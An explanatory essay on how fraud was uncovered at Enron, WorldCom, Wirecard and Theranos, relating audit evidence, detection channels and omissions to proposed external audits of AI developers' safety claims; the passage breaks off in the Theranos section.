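# How Falsified Corporate Records Were Uncovered, and What It Means for Auditing AI Developers

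## What a falsified record is, and what an audit promises

A falsified corporate record is a ledger, test report or other business document that someone in a company has deliberately made false by inventing or omitting information. Enron, Wirecard and Theranos kept such records for years while investors and regulators relied on them. Most evidence on how falsified records are uncovered comes from financial reporting, because the law has long required companies that sell shares to the public to let outsiders check their accounts.

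Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now also publish accounts of how they trained a model, which dangerous abilities they tested for, and what they did about the ones they found. Few outsiders can check these accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that the public has limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. The experts accept that some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

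### The external audit

In an external audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts its managers prepared are fairly stated. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, sets the US rules for this work. Under *AS 1000*, the PCAOB's standard on an auditor's general duties, the auditor must be independent of the company and may not assume that its managers are either honest or dishonest. A favorable opinion means that the accounts are fair in all "material" respects, roughly those important enough to affect an investor's decision.

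The company under audit pays the auditor. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, a listed company's audit committee chooses the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. The committee consists of board members who take no other fees from the company, so the managers whose accounts are being examined don't choose the auditor. The same law bars the audit firm from keeping the client's books and requires the lead partner to step aside after five years.

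The law also requires an auditor who finds a probable illegal act to first tell management and make sure that the audit committee knows. If the act is serious enough to change the auditor's report and nobody corrects it, the auditor must tell the full board, and the company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. If the company doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its own report, whether or not it resigns. So the people under suspicion will often learn what the auditor has found well before any outsider does.

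In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar arrangement for AI developers, in which outside experts would verify a developer's safety and security claims using information the public cannot see. They consider payment by the audited company a weakness and call for urgent work on alternatives.

An audit promises reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The auditor gathers evidence until the risk of giving a wrong opinion is acceptably low. Checking everything is rarely practical, so auditors often test a sample of the items in an account and draw a conclusion about the whole. Under the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, an original document is generally more reliable than a copy, and information from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than information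 from inside the company. This makes third-party confirmation valuable. For instance, the auditor asks a bank how much money the company holds there, and the bank answers the auditor directly.

### Error and fraud

Intent separates fraud from error in a company's records. An entry of $91,000 instead of $19,000 looks the same whether a clerk mistyped the figure or a finance director inflated it to impress a lender.

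The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries outside the United States follow. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. A small sum can be material if a senior manager falsified it, because the falsification casts doubt on everything else that manager has signed. Auditors identify or suspect fraud, but they do not rule on whether it has occurred in the legal sense.

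Reasonable assurance covers both error and fraud, but it is weaker against fraud because someone committing fraud may well forge an invoice to support a false entry, which someone who made a mistake would not usually do. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud, auditors need not be experts in spotting forgeries and rarely authenticate documents. Collusion makes fraud even harder to detect, since several employees can give the auditor the same false explanation and an outside party involved in the scheme can return a false confirmation. Fraud by managers is harder to catch than fraud by junior staff because managers can alter the records themselves or override the controls that would stop other employees.

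The IAASB does not accept any of this as an excuse for weak evidence. The IAASB (2025) cited worldwide scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud when it announced the revised standard, which applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

Audits of AI developers would have the same gap. Brundage and colleagues expect the lighter audits on their proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels to catch some honest mistakes but to be less likely to catch deliberate deception.

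### Fabricated and missing entries

A fabricated entry is a record of something that does not exist or did not happen, such as an expense claim for a taxi ride that nobody took. A missing entry is something real that was left out of the records, such as a cash sale that a café owner never rings up. Auditors use the term "existence or occurrence" for the requirement that every recorded transaction took place, and "completeness" for the requirement that the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them.

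Fabricated and omitted entries call for searches in opposite directions. To find a fabricated entry, an auditor can start from the books, pick out the taxi claim, ask for the receipt and call the taxi firm. But no sample of the café's sales ledger, however large, will turn up the unrecorded coffee. To find that, the auditor has to start from something outside the ledger that the sale would have affected, such as the supply of paper cups. If the café bought 10,000 cups, has 1,000 left and recorded 6,000 coffees, 3,000 cups are unaccounted for.

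Staff may have dropped some of those cups or drunk from them, so the gap is only a reason to ask questions. Compute accounting applies the same reasoning to AI by comparing the computing power a developer had with the uses it declares. Brundage and colleagues caution that a developer that cannot account for its computing power may be misleading its auditors, or may have lost track of its own activities.

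An undisclosed training run is a missing entry. That makes it the harder kind to find by reading what the developer hands over.

### Who finds out, and when

A detection channel is the kind of person or body that first brought a falsification to light. It may be an auditor or regulator, whose job includes looking for it, or a journalist. It may also be a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone who can act on it or publish it, or a short seller, an investor who profits if the company's share price falls and so has a reason to look for bad news.

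These channels overlap, so a fraud credited to an audit may have first been found by an employee. US law requires audit committees to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. Under the IAASB standard, managers must confirm in writing that they have told the auditor about any allegations of fraud from employees, former employees, analysts or regulators. The auditor must treat any allegation it receives as suspected fraud.

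Much of the confusion about who uncovered a fraud comes from treating first suspicion, public exposure and official proof as one event. Suppose a warehouse supervisor notices that her company has booked sales of goods still on her shelves. A year later, a newspaper publishes her account, and three years after that, a court convicts the finance director. The supervisor first suspected the fraud, the newspaper exposed it and the prosecutor proved it, so each could claim to have uncovered it.

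Suspicion is easy to raise and often wrong. A missing contract or a ledger that does not add up can be a sign of fraud, but the PCAOB reminds auditors that people misfile contracts and make arithmetic mistakes, and that an accuser may be mistaken or have private motives. Official proof is far more reliable, but it comes late, and auditors cannot supply it because they have no power to decide that a crime took place. Public exposure falls somewhere between suspicion and official proof, and its reliability depends on the evidence published with it.

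### How developers train a model, and what records they keep

The AI models discussed here are very large networks of simple processing units. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. A training run is one continuous process of using data to adjust those weights. The largest runs, which give a model its general knowledge, take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

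A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers can return to it if something goes wrong, test it, release it, or start several training runs from it. One company may hold many checkpoints. Alongside the public product, Brundage and colleagues list experimental research models, previews for partners, and versions adapted for particular customers. They warn that an audit of the best-known model can miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

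Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller scale, for example to make it better at writing code. It can change all the weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that the developer can instead freeze the original weights and train a small add-on file, called an adapter, that works only with the exact version of the model it was trained on.

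Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In one common approach, developers train the model to do badly on text about the unwanted subject while training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. They then question it on the subject to see what knowledge remains.

Besides the checkpoints, this work may leave logs of each run, the settings and data that went into it, test results, records of which teams used which chips, and notes of decisions. How much survives depends on the developer's habits. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026), a paper about training models on a pair of linked computers, is a small example. Its first version did not state how a checkpoint specialized in cyber threats had been trained relative to an ordinary one. The corrected version reconstructs the answer from saved histories of typed commands and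 from data stored with the checkpoints. Both models came from the same starting checkpoint by the same 485-step recipe, except that the specialized model's training data included 338 extra conversations, about 0.03% of the total. Other details can't be recovered because nobody kept the logs of the two runs.

The missing entry shows no sign of deceit, and its authors corrected the omission themselves. But the two models scored almost identically on a general measure of prediction error (0.40233 and 0.40231), so anyone relying on that measure alone would have had no reason to suspect that the models had been trained differently.

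### An invented example: the virology model

Suppose a developer finds that a new model contains enough knowledge of virology to help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Before releasing the model, the developer publishes removal documentation, an account of how it removed the knowledge and tested the result. According to this document, the model went through one unlearning run and then scored no better than guessing on a test of virology questions.

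Staff tried unlearning four times, each time starting from the same checkpoint. The first three attempts failed, and they discarded them. The fourth passed the virology test. Some weeks later, another team fine-tuned the checkpoint that passed to improve its coding, and the company released the fine-tuned version. Nobody repeated the test. The documentation mentions neither the failed attempts nor the fine-tuning.

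Leaving out the three failures makes the account incomplete. The released model did go through exactly one unlearning run, so the sentence is true as written. Failed attempts are also routine, because developers typically alternate between training and testing until a model meets its target. Still, a reader who knew about the failures would trust the result less. Suppose an unlearning method does nothing useful but has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. A reader who thinks there was only one attempt would put the chance of a lucky pass at 5%, but over four independent attempts the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

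The omission would become a falsehood if the wording or the facts were slightly different. The developer would be wrong to write that it carried out only one unlearning run, or that its first attempt succeeded. Even the statement about the model would be untrue if each attempt had continued from the weights left by the last, because the released model would then have gone through four runs.

Leaving out the later fine-tuning makes the account false, because readers will take "the model" to mean the released one, which nobody tested. The account is false even if the virology knowledge never came back, and the developer does not yet know whether it did. There is reason to worry that it did. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines how fine-tuning for particular tasks degrades safety in variants of two small models, though that is evidence about safety in general, not about the return of unlearned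 virology knowledge. The developer could have kept its account true by adding one sentence that named the checkpoint it tested and disclosed the later training.

Both omissions are missing entries. If the company had reported a second virology test that never took place, that would be a fabricated one.

Whether the developer committed fraud depends on intent, which none of this establishes. The coding team may never have told the people who wrote the document about its run, in which case a false statement is an honest error. Managers who hid the three failures to make an unreliable method look reliable would have intended to deceive, even though what they published about the unlearning run was true. In financial reporting, an omission meant to mislead counts as fraud, just as a forged figure does. The checkpoints and logs could show which runs took place and in what order, but to establish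 intent, an investigator would need the messages and memories of the people who decided what to write down.

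## False accounts at Enron, WorldCom and Wirecard

Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, WorldCom recorded running costs as assets, and Wirecard reported cash it did not have. In each case a large audit firm approved the accounts for years. The boards of Enron and WorldCom commissioned long investigations, and US courts convicted senior managers at both companies, so the facts of those two cases are largely settled. The Munich court trying three former Wirecard managers has not yet reached a verdict, so the charges against them are still unproven.

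### Enron, 1997 to 2001

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, misstated its accounts mainly through partnerships that it passed off as independent businesses. Most of the detail comes from the Powers report, which a special committee of Enron's board finished in February 2002. William Powers, the dean of the University of Texas law school, led the committee.

Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave a partnership's debts off its balance sheet if an outsider controlled the partnership and outside investors had put in real money equal to at least 3% of its assets. In November 1997, Enron used a partnership called Chewco to buy out a pension fund's share of a joint investment venture. Michael Kopper, an Enron finance employee, ran Chewco. Most of the supposed outside money came from Barclays, a British bank, which insisted on $6.6 million in cash reserves as security.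 Those reserves put Chewco below the 3% requirement, but Enron left it off the balance sheet anyway. When Enron later put Chewco and the venture back into its accounts, its debt for 1997 rose by $711 million, and its reported profit of $105 million for that year fell by $28 million.

In 1999 Enron's board let Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, run two partnerships that did business with the company. One of them helped set up four vehicles called the Raptors, which were meant to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments. If a stake worth $100 million fell to $40 million, for example, a Raptor would owe Enron $60 million, and Enron would book that claim as income, canceling the loss. But the Raptors could pay only because they held Enron's own shares, or rights to them, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. The Powers committee calculated that the Raptors inflated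 Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001. It also found that Fastow made at least $30 million from his partnerships.

Some insiders objected early. In March 2000 the treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, complained to Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, that Fastow's two roles put McMahon's staff in an impossible position when they negotiated with Fastow's partnerships. McMahon soon moved to another job. Skilling told the committee that he remembered the complaint as being about pay. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, disputed several of Enron's accounting treatments. Andersen took Bass off Enron matters in March 2001, after Enron complained about him.

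Outsiders had only Enron's published accounts to work from. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil reported in a regional edition of *The Wall Street Journal* that energy-trading companies were booking their own estimates of future profits as current income. The short seller James Chanos read the article and examined Enron's filings. He later told Congress that he found a poor return on capital, heavy share sales by executives, and a note on dealings with an Enron officer's partnership that he read repeatedly without understanding. His fund began betting against Enron in November 2000. In March 2001 Bethany McLean asked in *Fortune* how Enron made its money. None of them could prove that the accounts were false, and Enron's share price stayed high for months.

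Skilling, by then chief executive, resigned on August 14, 2001. The next day Sherron Watkins, a vice president who worked for Fastow, sent an anonymous letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. A week later she met Lay and gave him a longer memo on the Raptors, warning that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals." She also called a former colleague at Andersen, who passed her concerns to the partners in charge of the audit.

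Lay gave the complaint to Vinson & Elkins, Enron's regular law firm, although Watkins had warned him that the firm had worked on some of the deals. Enron and the lawyers agreed that they would not second-guess Andersen's accounting advice. On October 15 the lawyers advised that the facts did not call for a wider investigation. The Powers committee believed that those narrow terms had largely predetermined the result.

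The next day Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. Lay told analysts on a call that shareholders' equity had also shrunk by $1.2 billion, which the press release had not mentioned. On October 17 Rebecca Smith and John Emshwiller reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that part of the losses was linked to Fastow's partnerships. Two days later they used internal partnership documents to report that he had made millions from the partnerships. The SEC also sent its first questions on October 17 and had opened a formal investigation by the end of the month.

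As the SEC asked questions, Enron and Andersen reviewed the Chewco documents again and concluded that the cash reserves broke the 3% rule. On November 8, 2001, four years after the Chewco deal, Enron restated its accounts back to 1997, erasing nearly $600 million of profit. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

The public learned of Watkins's memo only in January 2002, when congressional investigators released it, although she often gets the credit for exposing Enron. Her warning had reached the chairman and the auditor, the two parties best placed to act, seven weeks before the October 2001 announcement. The press and the SEC forced them to take the matter further. The document that forced the restatement had been in the files since 1997.

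Meanwhile, on October 23, David Duncan, the partner who led Andersen's Enron audit, told his team to comply with the firm's policy on discarding documents, and staff shredded papers until the SEC's subpoena arrived in November. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but this came too late to save the firm. Fastow pleaded guilty in 2004. A jury convicted Lay and Skilling in 2006, but Lay died before sentencing and a judge vacated his conviction.

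### WorldCom, 1999 to 2002

WorldCom, a telephone and internet company in Mississippi, paid other carriers to complete its customers' calls. These "line costs" were its largest expense. A special committee of WorldCom's board reported in March 2003 that managers had understated them by more than $7 billion between the second quarter of 1999 and the first quarter of 2002.

At first WorldCom's accountants drew down reserves, money set aside for bills that had not yet arrived. By early 2001 there was little left, and Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, told them to record some line costs as assets instead. A $1 billion bill lowers that year's profit by $1 billion if it is recorded as an expense, but by only $100 million a year if it is recorded as an asset with a ten-year life. The accountants moved $771 million this way for the first quarter of 2001, and between $610 million and $931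 million in each of the next four quarters.

Several people knew that something was wrong. In spring 2000 Steven Brabbs, a finance executive in London, found that headquarters had cut his division's line costs by $33.6 million without supporting paperwork. He raised it with his superiors and with Andersen, which also audited WorldCom. The entry stood, and the controller, David Myers, later told Brabbs not to meet with Andersen again. In the fall of 2000 Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, two accountants who had made false entries at headquarters, thought about resigning. Sullivan persuaded them that the problem was temporary, and they stayed and made more false entries.

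Cynthia Cooper ran WorldCom's internal audit department, which mostly reviewed how efficiently the business worked and left the accounts to Andersen. In early 2002 the head of the wireless business complained to her that Sullivan's staff had taken $400 million from reserves his division needed to cover unpaid customer bills. Andersen saw no problem, but Cooper took the matter to the board's audit committee. Sullivan backed down, then warned her to stay out of the wireless division's affairs. In March the SEC began asking about other parts of WorldCom's accounting.

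In May, a colleague in Texas sent Cooper's deputy, Glyn Smith, a local newspaper article about a former WorldCom employee who said the company had fired him after he questioned its capital spending. Cooper's team started its planned audit of that spending early. The figures they received did not match, and finance staff attributed the difference to "prepaid capacity," a term nobody on the team had heard. Sullivan's department controlled access to most of the accounting system, but Gene Morse, an auditor skilled with computers, found a way in through software that the technology department was testing. According to a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction, Morse ran his searches at night because they slowed the servers, and copied what he found to a disc in case somebody destroyed the originals.

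On May 28 Morse found an entry of about $500 million in the asset accounts with no paperwork behind it. By early June the team had found about $2 billion in such entries. On June 11 Sullivan asked Cooper to put off the audit until after the third quarter. She refused, and the next day she and Smith took the entries to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee. They also showed the entries to KPMG, which had replaced Andersen as WorldCom's auditor only a few weeks earlier.

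Cooper and Smith then questioned the accountants directly. On June 17 Vinson admitted that she had made entries without support, and Myers conceded that no accounting standard justified them. Sullivan still defended the transfers before the audit committee on June 20, arguing that WorldCom was paying for unused lines that would earn revenue later. KPMG and Andersen rejected the argument. On June 25, four weeks after Morse's discovery and three years after the first false entries, the board fired Sullivan and WorldCom announced that it had overstated its earnings by $3.8 billion. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on July 21. A jury convicted its former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, in 2005, and Sullivan, Myers, Vinson and Normand pleaded guilty.

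Anyone who saw the transfers could easily recognize them as false, since each was a large sum in the ledger with no invoice or contract behind it, but Andersen had not seen them. The special committee found that WorldCom had refused Andersen's requests for access to the computerized ledger and had altered some of the schedules it handed over. It also blamed Andersen for neither insisting on access nor telling the board's audit committee that managers were refusing it, even though Andersen rated WorldCom a highest-risk client. Andersen relied heavily on looking for unexpected movements in the accounts, and the false entries were made to keep the figures steady.

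### Wirecard, 2015 to 2020

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for online merchants. It said that in countries where it had no license, partner companies processed payments for merchants it had referred to them. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned, describes how the money was supposed to move. A partner would take its commission out of the merchants' fees and owe Wirecard the rest. Because Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses from refunds and fines, a trustee would hold much of what it was owed in escrow accounts as security. Wirecard could therefore record large profits without the money passing through a bank account it controlled.

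In 2008, before the fraud charges, officials of a German shareholders' association criticized Wirecard's accounts. The officials had bet against the company's shares, and prosecutors investigated them for market manipulation. Wirecard hired the accounting firm EY to look into the criticism, and EY soon became its regular auditor.

In April 2015 Dan McCrum began a series of articles in the *Financial Times* on gaps in Wirecard's published accounts. J Capital, a research firm whose clients included short sellers, visited Wirecard's Asian offices that year and reported finding much less business there than the company described. In February 2016 two short sellers, writing anonymously as Zatarra Research, accused Wirecard of helping to launder money. The shares fell sharply, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, opened an investigation into possible market manipulation by the critics.

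In Germany, a private body called the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) checked listed companies' accounts first, and BaFin could step in afterward. ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, assessed both bodies' handling of Wirecard in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts when some of the allegations appeared, and ESMA concluded that it should have pursued them more thoroughly. FREP then failed to select Wirecard for examination between 2016 and 2018, despite the international press coverage, and BaFin didn't ask it to. ESMA found that both bodies had enough skilled staff, but BaFin's accounts team was sometimes unaware of press reports that had caused sharp falls in Wirecard's share price.

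The first large set of internal documents came from Singapore. In early 2018 a member of the finance staff there told Pav Gill, Wirecard's senior lawyer for the region, that a manager was teaching colleagues how to invent transactions. Gill started an internal inquiry, and an outside law firm reported in May 2018 that it had found signs of forgery. Gill says that the company forced him out later that year, after the board member Jan Marsalek had taken control of the matter. Gill left with a large archive of emails, and his mother contacted journalists. The *Financial Times* published the first article based on the documents on January 30, 2019, reporting backdated contracts and money that moved in circles.

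BaFin treated the article mainly as a possible attack on the share price. On February 18, 2019, it banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, its first such ban on a single company's shares. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two *Financial Times* journalists, McCrum and Stefania Palma. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020 for lack of evidence. ESMA also found that staff on BaFin's market abuse team, who gathered the information used to judge such risks, had traded Wirecard securities.

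In early 2019 BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's half-year accounts for 2018, but the request did not cover the partner business. That spring the *Financial Times* reported that three partners had supplied 95% of Wirecard's 2016 profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. One of them, in Dubai, had supposedly produced more profit from €4.2 billion of payments than Wirecard made from the rest of the €62 billion it processed that year. FREP and BaFin did not widen the examination until October, which ESMA considered too late. Meanwhile, EY did extra work on the Singapore allegations and approved the 2018 accounts.

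On October 15, 2019, the *Financial Times* published internal spreadsheets that named 34 customers of the Dubai partner. Its reporters had tried to contact all of them, which anyone with the list could have done. Some of the businesses had apparently closed before the payments attributed to them. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG on October 31 to investigate the allegations.

### What KPMG could not find

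KPMG investigated for six months and told the supervisory board in writing that Wirecard was delaying its work. Some documents arrived months late and others never arrived. Almost all the documents KPMG received were electronic copies that it could not authenticate. Wirecard said that nobody took minutes of management board meetings, and that there were no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017. But EY gave KPMG minutes of the quarterly meetings on April 23, 2020, four days before the report was due.

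The trustee in Singapore ended its work for Wirecard in the last quarter of 2019 and stopped answering the company's questions. A law firm in the Philippines took over in November 2019, but the board resolution appointing it was dated February 2020. KPMG received no evidence that anyone at Wirecard had checked whether either trustee was reliable.

On April 27, 2020, KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the partner revenues from 2016 to 2018 existed. It had traced €85 million in payments from the partners through statements from Wirecard's own bank, but it had seen no bank statements for about €1 billion in supposed payments to the trustee's accounts.

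The report was damaging, but KPMG did not accuse anyone of fraud, and Wirecard used that in its defense. NZ Herald reported that the chief executive, Markus Braun, called the report a "big step forward" and denied that there was any doubt about the account balances. EY saw a draft the day before publication. According to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*, EY warned Wirecard that readers would conclude KPMG could not account for about half of the company's revenue and all of its operating profit.

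One of KPMG's interim results favored Wirecard. The company had supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and KPMG had found no material difference between them and the accounts, nor any serious reason to doubt that they were authentic. KPMG stressed that this work was unfinished. But a company that invents its sales can also invent records that match them, and comparing the two will not reveal the fraud.

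Some of the documents KPMG received were forged. According to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), people familiar with the case said the former head of accounting had admitted forging papers that KPMG had requested about a €50 million payment, supposedly from one of the escrow accounts. Police found evidence that the forged papers had gone to both KPMG and EY. The accountant denied any part in the wider fraud.

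### What EY had accepted as proof of the cash

For the years 2016 to 2018, EY's main evidence that the escrow money existed was written confirmation from the trustee. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, and had not asked OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the accounts, to confirm the balances directly. Wirecard defended its partner revenues in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review*, published on May 3, 2020, maintaining that they had passed the checks of a normal annual audit. It listed contracts, invoices, statements of account, and balance confirmations from the partners and trustees, but no confirmation from a bank.

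The trustee worked for Wirecard and was only describing an account at another bank. Its letter was therefore weaker evidence than a confirmation from the bank itself, though it could look like the third-party confirmation that auditors value because a trustee is an outside party. If the trustee was mistaken or dishonest, its confirmations were worthless, however many it signed. A statement that OCBC sent straight to EY would have tested whether the account existed.

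When the money supposedly moved to the Philippines, EY asked the banks there for confirmations. By mid-March 2020 it had received two, which named Wirecard companies as the beneficiaries of the accounts. KPMG saw the confirmations but would not rely on them because they hadn't come directly from the central departments that handle auditors' inquiries. The pandemic had delayed confirmation from those departments.

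In June, EY raised the matter with the head offices of the two banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. They replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Both banks later connected the documents to junior employees, which may explain why KPMG had wanted answers from a central department. Wirecard told investors on June 18 that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion of cash, and on June 22 that the money probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts.

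In its defense, EY said the fraud was elaborate, involved people in several countries and was designed to deceive both investors and auditors. The forged documents support this, and auditing standards accept that a competent audit can miss fraud when people collude. But the fraud collapsed within days of EY asking the banks' head offices about the accounts, so it is hard to argue that only extraordinary measures could have exposed it.

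EY had also received warnings. The *Financial Times* later reported that an EY employee had alleged fraud by Wirecard managers in 2016, in connection with a purchase in India. The German parliament, the Bundestag, set up a committee of inquiry, which asked the auditor Martin Wambach to review EY's files. Wambach concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud and had accepted oral assurances from managers on important questions. The committee's final report that June also criticized BaFin and FREP.

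### The trial, the sanctions and the civil suits in late 2026

The criminal trial of Braun and two other former managers began in Munich in December 2022. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, an agency report of December 3, 2026, the court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, though the date could be postponed again. Prosecutors are due to make their sentencing requests on December 10. They put the damage at €3 billion and allege that the managers inflated the accounts for years while bank loans kept the loss-making company in business.

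Nobody at the trial disputes that there was fraud on a huge scale, only who committed it. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. Braun, in custody since July 2020, says that he knew nothing, that the partner business was real, and that Marsalek, who disappeared in 2020, stole the proceeds with others. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reported that the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called this account speculation in September and said that a long investigation had produced no sign that the partner business existed or that anyone had embezzled money from it. His remarks strongly suggest which way the court is leaning, but they are not a verdict. In 2022, a separate civil court in Munich declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void.

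Germany's audit regulator ruled in April 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audit clients among listed and similar companies, and fined five individual auditors.

Investors have had less success against EY. They had combined their claims over the 2014 to 2018 accounts in a model case, a German procedure in which one ruling decides questions common to many suits. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that claims against EY do not belong in it. According to Knauth's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026), the court reasoned that the model case covers only false information given to the market, and that Wirecard's managers, not EY, published the accounts. Shareholders can still sue EY individually for failing in its duties as auditor. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY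 im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that their lawyers want to restart suits that had been on hold. No court has yet decided in these proceedings whether EY owes the shareholders anything. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reported in November that about 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing.

### Channel, evidence and delay

Each delay in this table ends on the date the company admitted that its accounts were wrong. Wirecard's delay starts with its 2014 accounts, the earliest in the investors' case, and no court has ruled on when its fraud began.

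| Company | Main detection channel | Evidence that ended the concealment | Delay from first false accounts | Delay from first known warning in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Journalists, then the SEC | Papers showing that Chewco lacked enough outside capital | 4 years | About 20 months, from the treasurer's complaint |
| WorldCom | Internal auditors | Ledger entries with no supporting documents | 3 years | About 2 years, from the London executive's complaint |
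| Wirecard | Journalists, using an employee's documents | Two banks' statements that the accounts did not exist | About 5 years (alleged) | About 5 years, from the first *Financial Times* articles |

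## False technical claims at Theranos and Volkswagen

Theranos, a blood-testing company in California, and Volkswagen, the German carmaker, made false claims about what their machines could do. Accounts record only what a machine cost and earned, so better bookkeeping would not have shown whether these claims were true. An AI developer's claims about a model are more like these than like Enron's partnerships or Wirecard's missing cash.

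### What Theranos claimed and what it ran

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003. She and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, who became its president, promised fast, accurate and cheap laboratory tests from a drop of blood from a fingertip. According to Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's appeals opinion in *USA v. Holmes* (2025), Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples, but only 12 ever ran on the Edison, the one Theranos device that tested patients' blood. Staff ran other tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which they had modified. Many customers had blood drawn from a vein rather than a fingertip.

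Holmes and Balwani hid the other manufacturers' machines from investors. Employees testified that they seated important visitors in a room with a Theranos device, which appeared to be testing the visitors' blood. The device was running a "null protocol" instead, and staff tested some of the samples out of sight on another company's machine.

### Why investors and partners believed it

Theranos was privately held, so it did not have to publish audited accounts. It still raised more than $700 million, as Fortune (2018) reported when the SEC charged the company with fraud.

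A financial audit would have caught some of Theranos's lies, but it would not have shown whether the company's Edison device could measure vitamin D. Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and lost $149 million over the two years, yet one investor testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him the company had earned $200 million from the Department of Defense.

Investors relied on what looked like outside confirmation that the Theranos device worked. Holmes added the logos of Pfizer and two other drug companies to favorable reports about the device, then told the pharmacy chain Walgreens that the reports were the companies' independent validation. None of the three had validated the technology or agreed to the use of its logo. Pfizer had reviewed the technology in 2008. Its scientist Shane Weber concluded that the system was not ready for clinical use, according to *Shane Weber*, a page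 in the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive, an unofficial collection of trial transcripts. A call to Pfizer could have revealed that the reports were not its validation, much as a call to two banks exposed the fraud at Wirecard.

Walgreens began offering Theranos's tests in its stores in the fall of 2013, which reassured investors. The journalist John Carreyrou reported in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Walgreens had hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, who asked to see Theranos's laboratory and was refused. Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly because it feared losing the deal to a rival.

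Theranos also had a famous board. One member, the retired general James Mattis, testified that Holmes was at first his main source of information about the company. The Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts* records that he invested about $85,000 and had no scientific training to help him check what she told him. *Fortune* put Holmes on its cover in June 2014, as Sen (2026) recounts in the magazine's *Elizabeth Holmes's Fortune cover star moment*. An investor could point to the drug companies, the pharmacy chain, the general and the magazine, but none of them had shown that the device worked.

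### Proficiency testing and the staff who objected

US laboratories must take part in proficiency testing. An outside body sends a laboratory samples, the laboratory reports its results, and the outside body compares them with the known or expected values. Federal rules require staff to treat these samples the same way they treat patients' samples, so that the results reflect the accuracy of the tests patients receive.

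In early 2014 Theranos staff split some proficiency samples and ran them on both the Edison and conventional machines. Carreyrou reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a marker of prostate cancer. Balwani told staff that the samples should never have been run on the Edison, and the company reported only the conventional results. Theranos argued that its technology was too unusual to compare with that of other laboratories and needed a different form of assessment. But it was using the Edison on patients, so the good results that regulators received did not show how accurate those patients' tests were.

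Erika Cheung, who worked at Theranos from October 2013 until about April 2014, saw the company's Edison blood-testing device repeatedly fail quality control, the routine check in which staff run a sample of known value before they test patients. According to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*, staff often deleted two of the six readings behind a result, with no set rule for choosing them. For example, if the acceptable range is 18 to 22 and the readings are 19, 20, 20, 21, 31 and 33, the average is 24, which fails. Deleting the two highest readings lowers the average to 20, the middle of the range.

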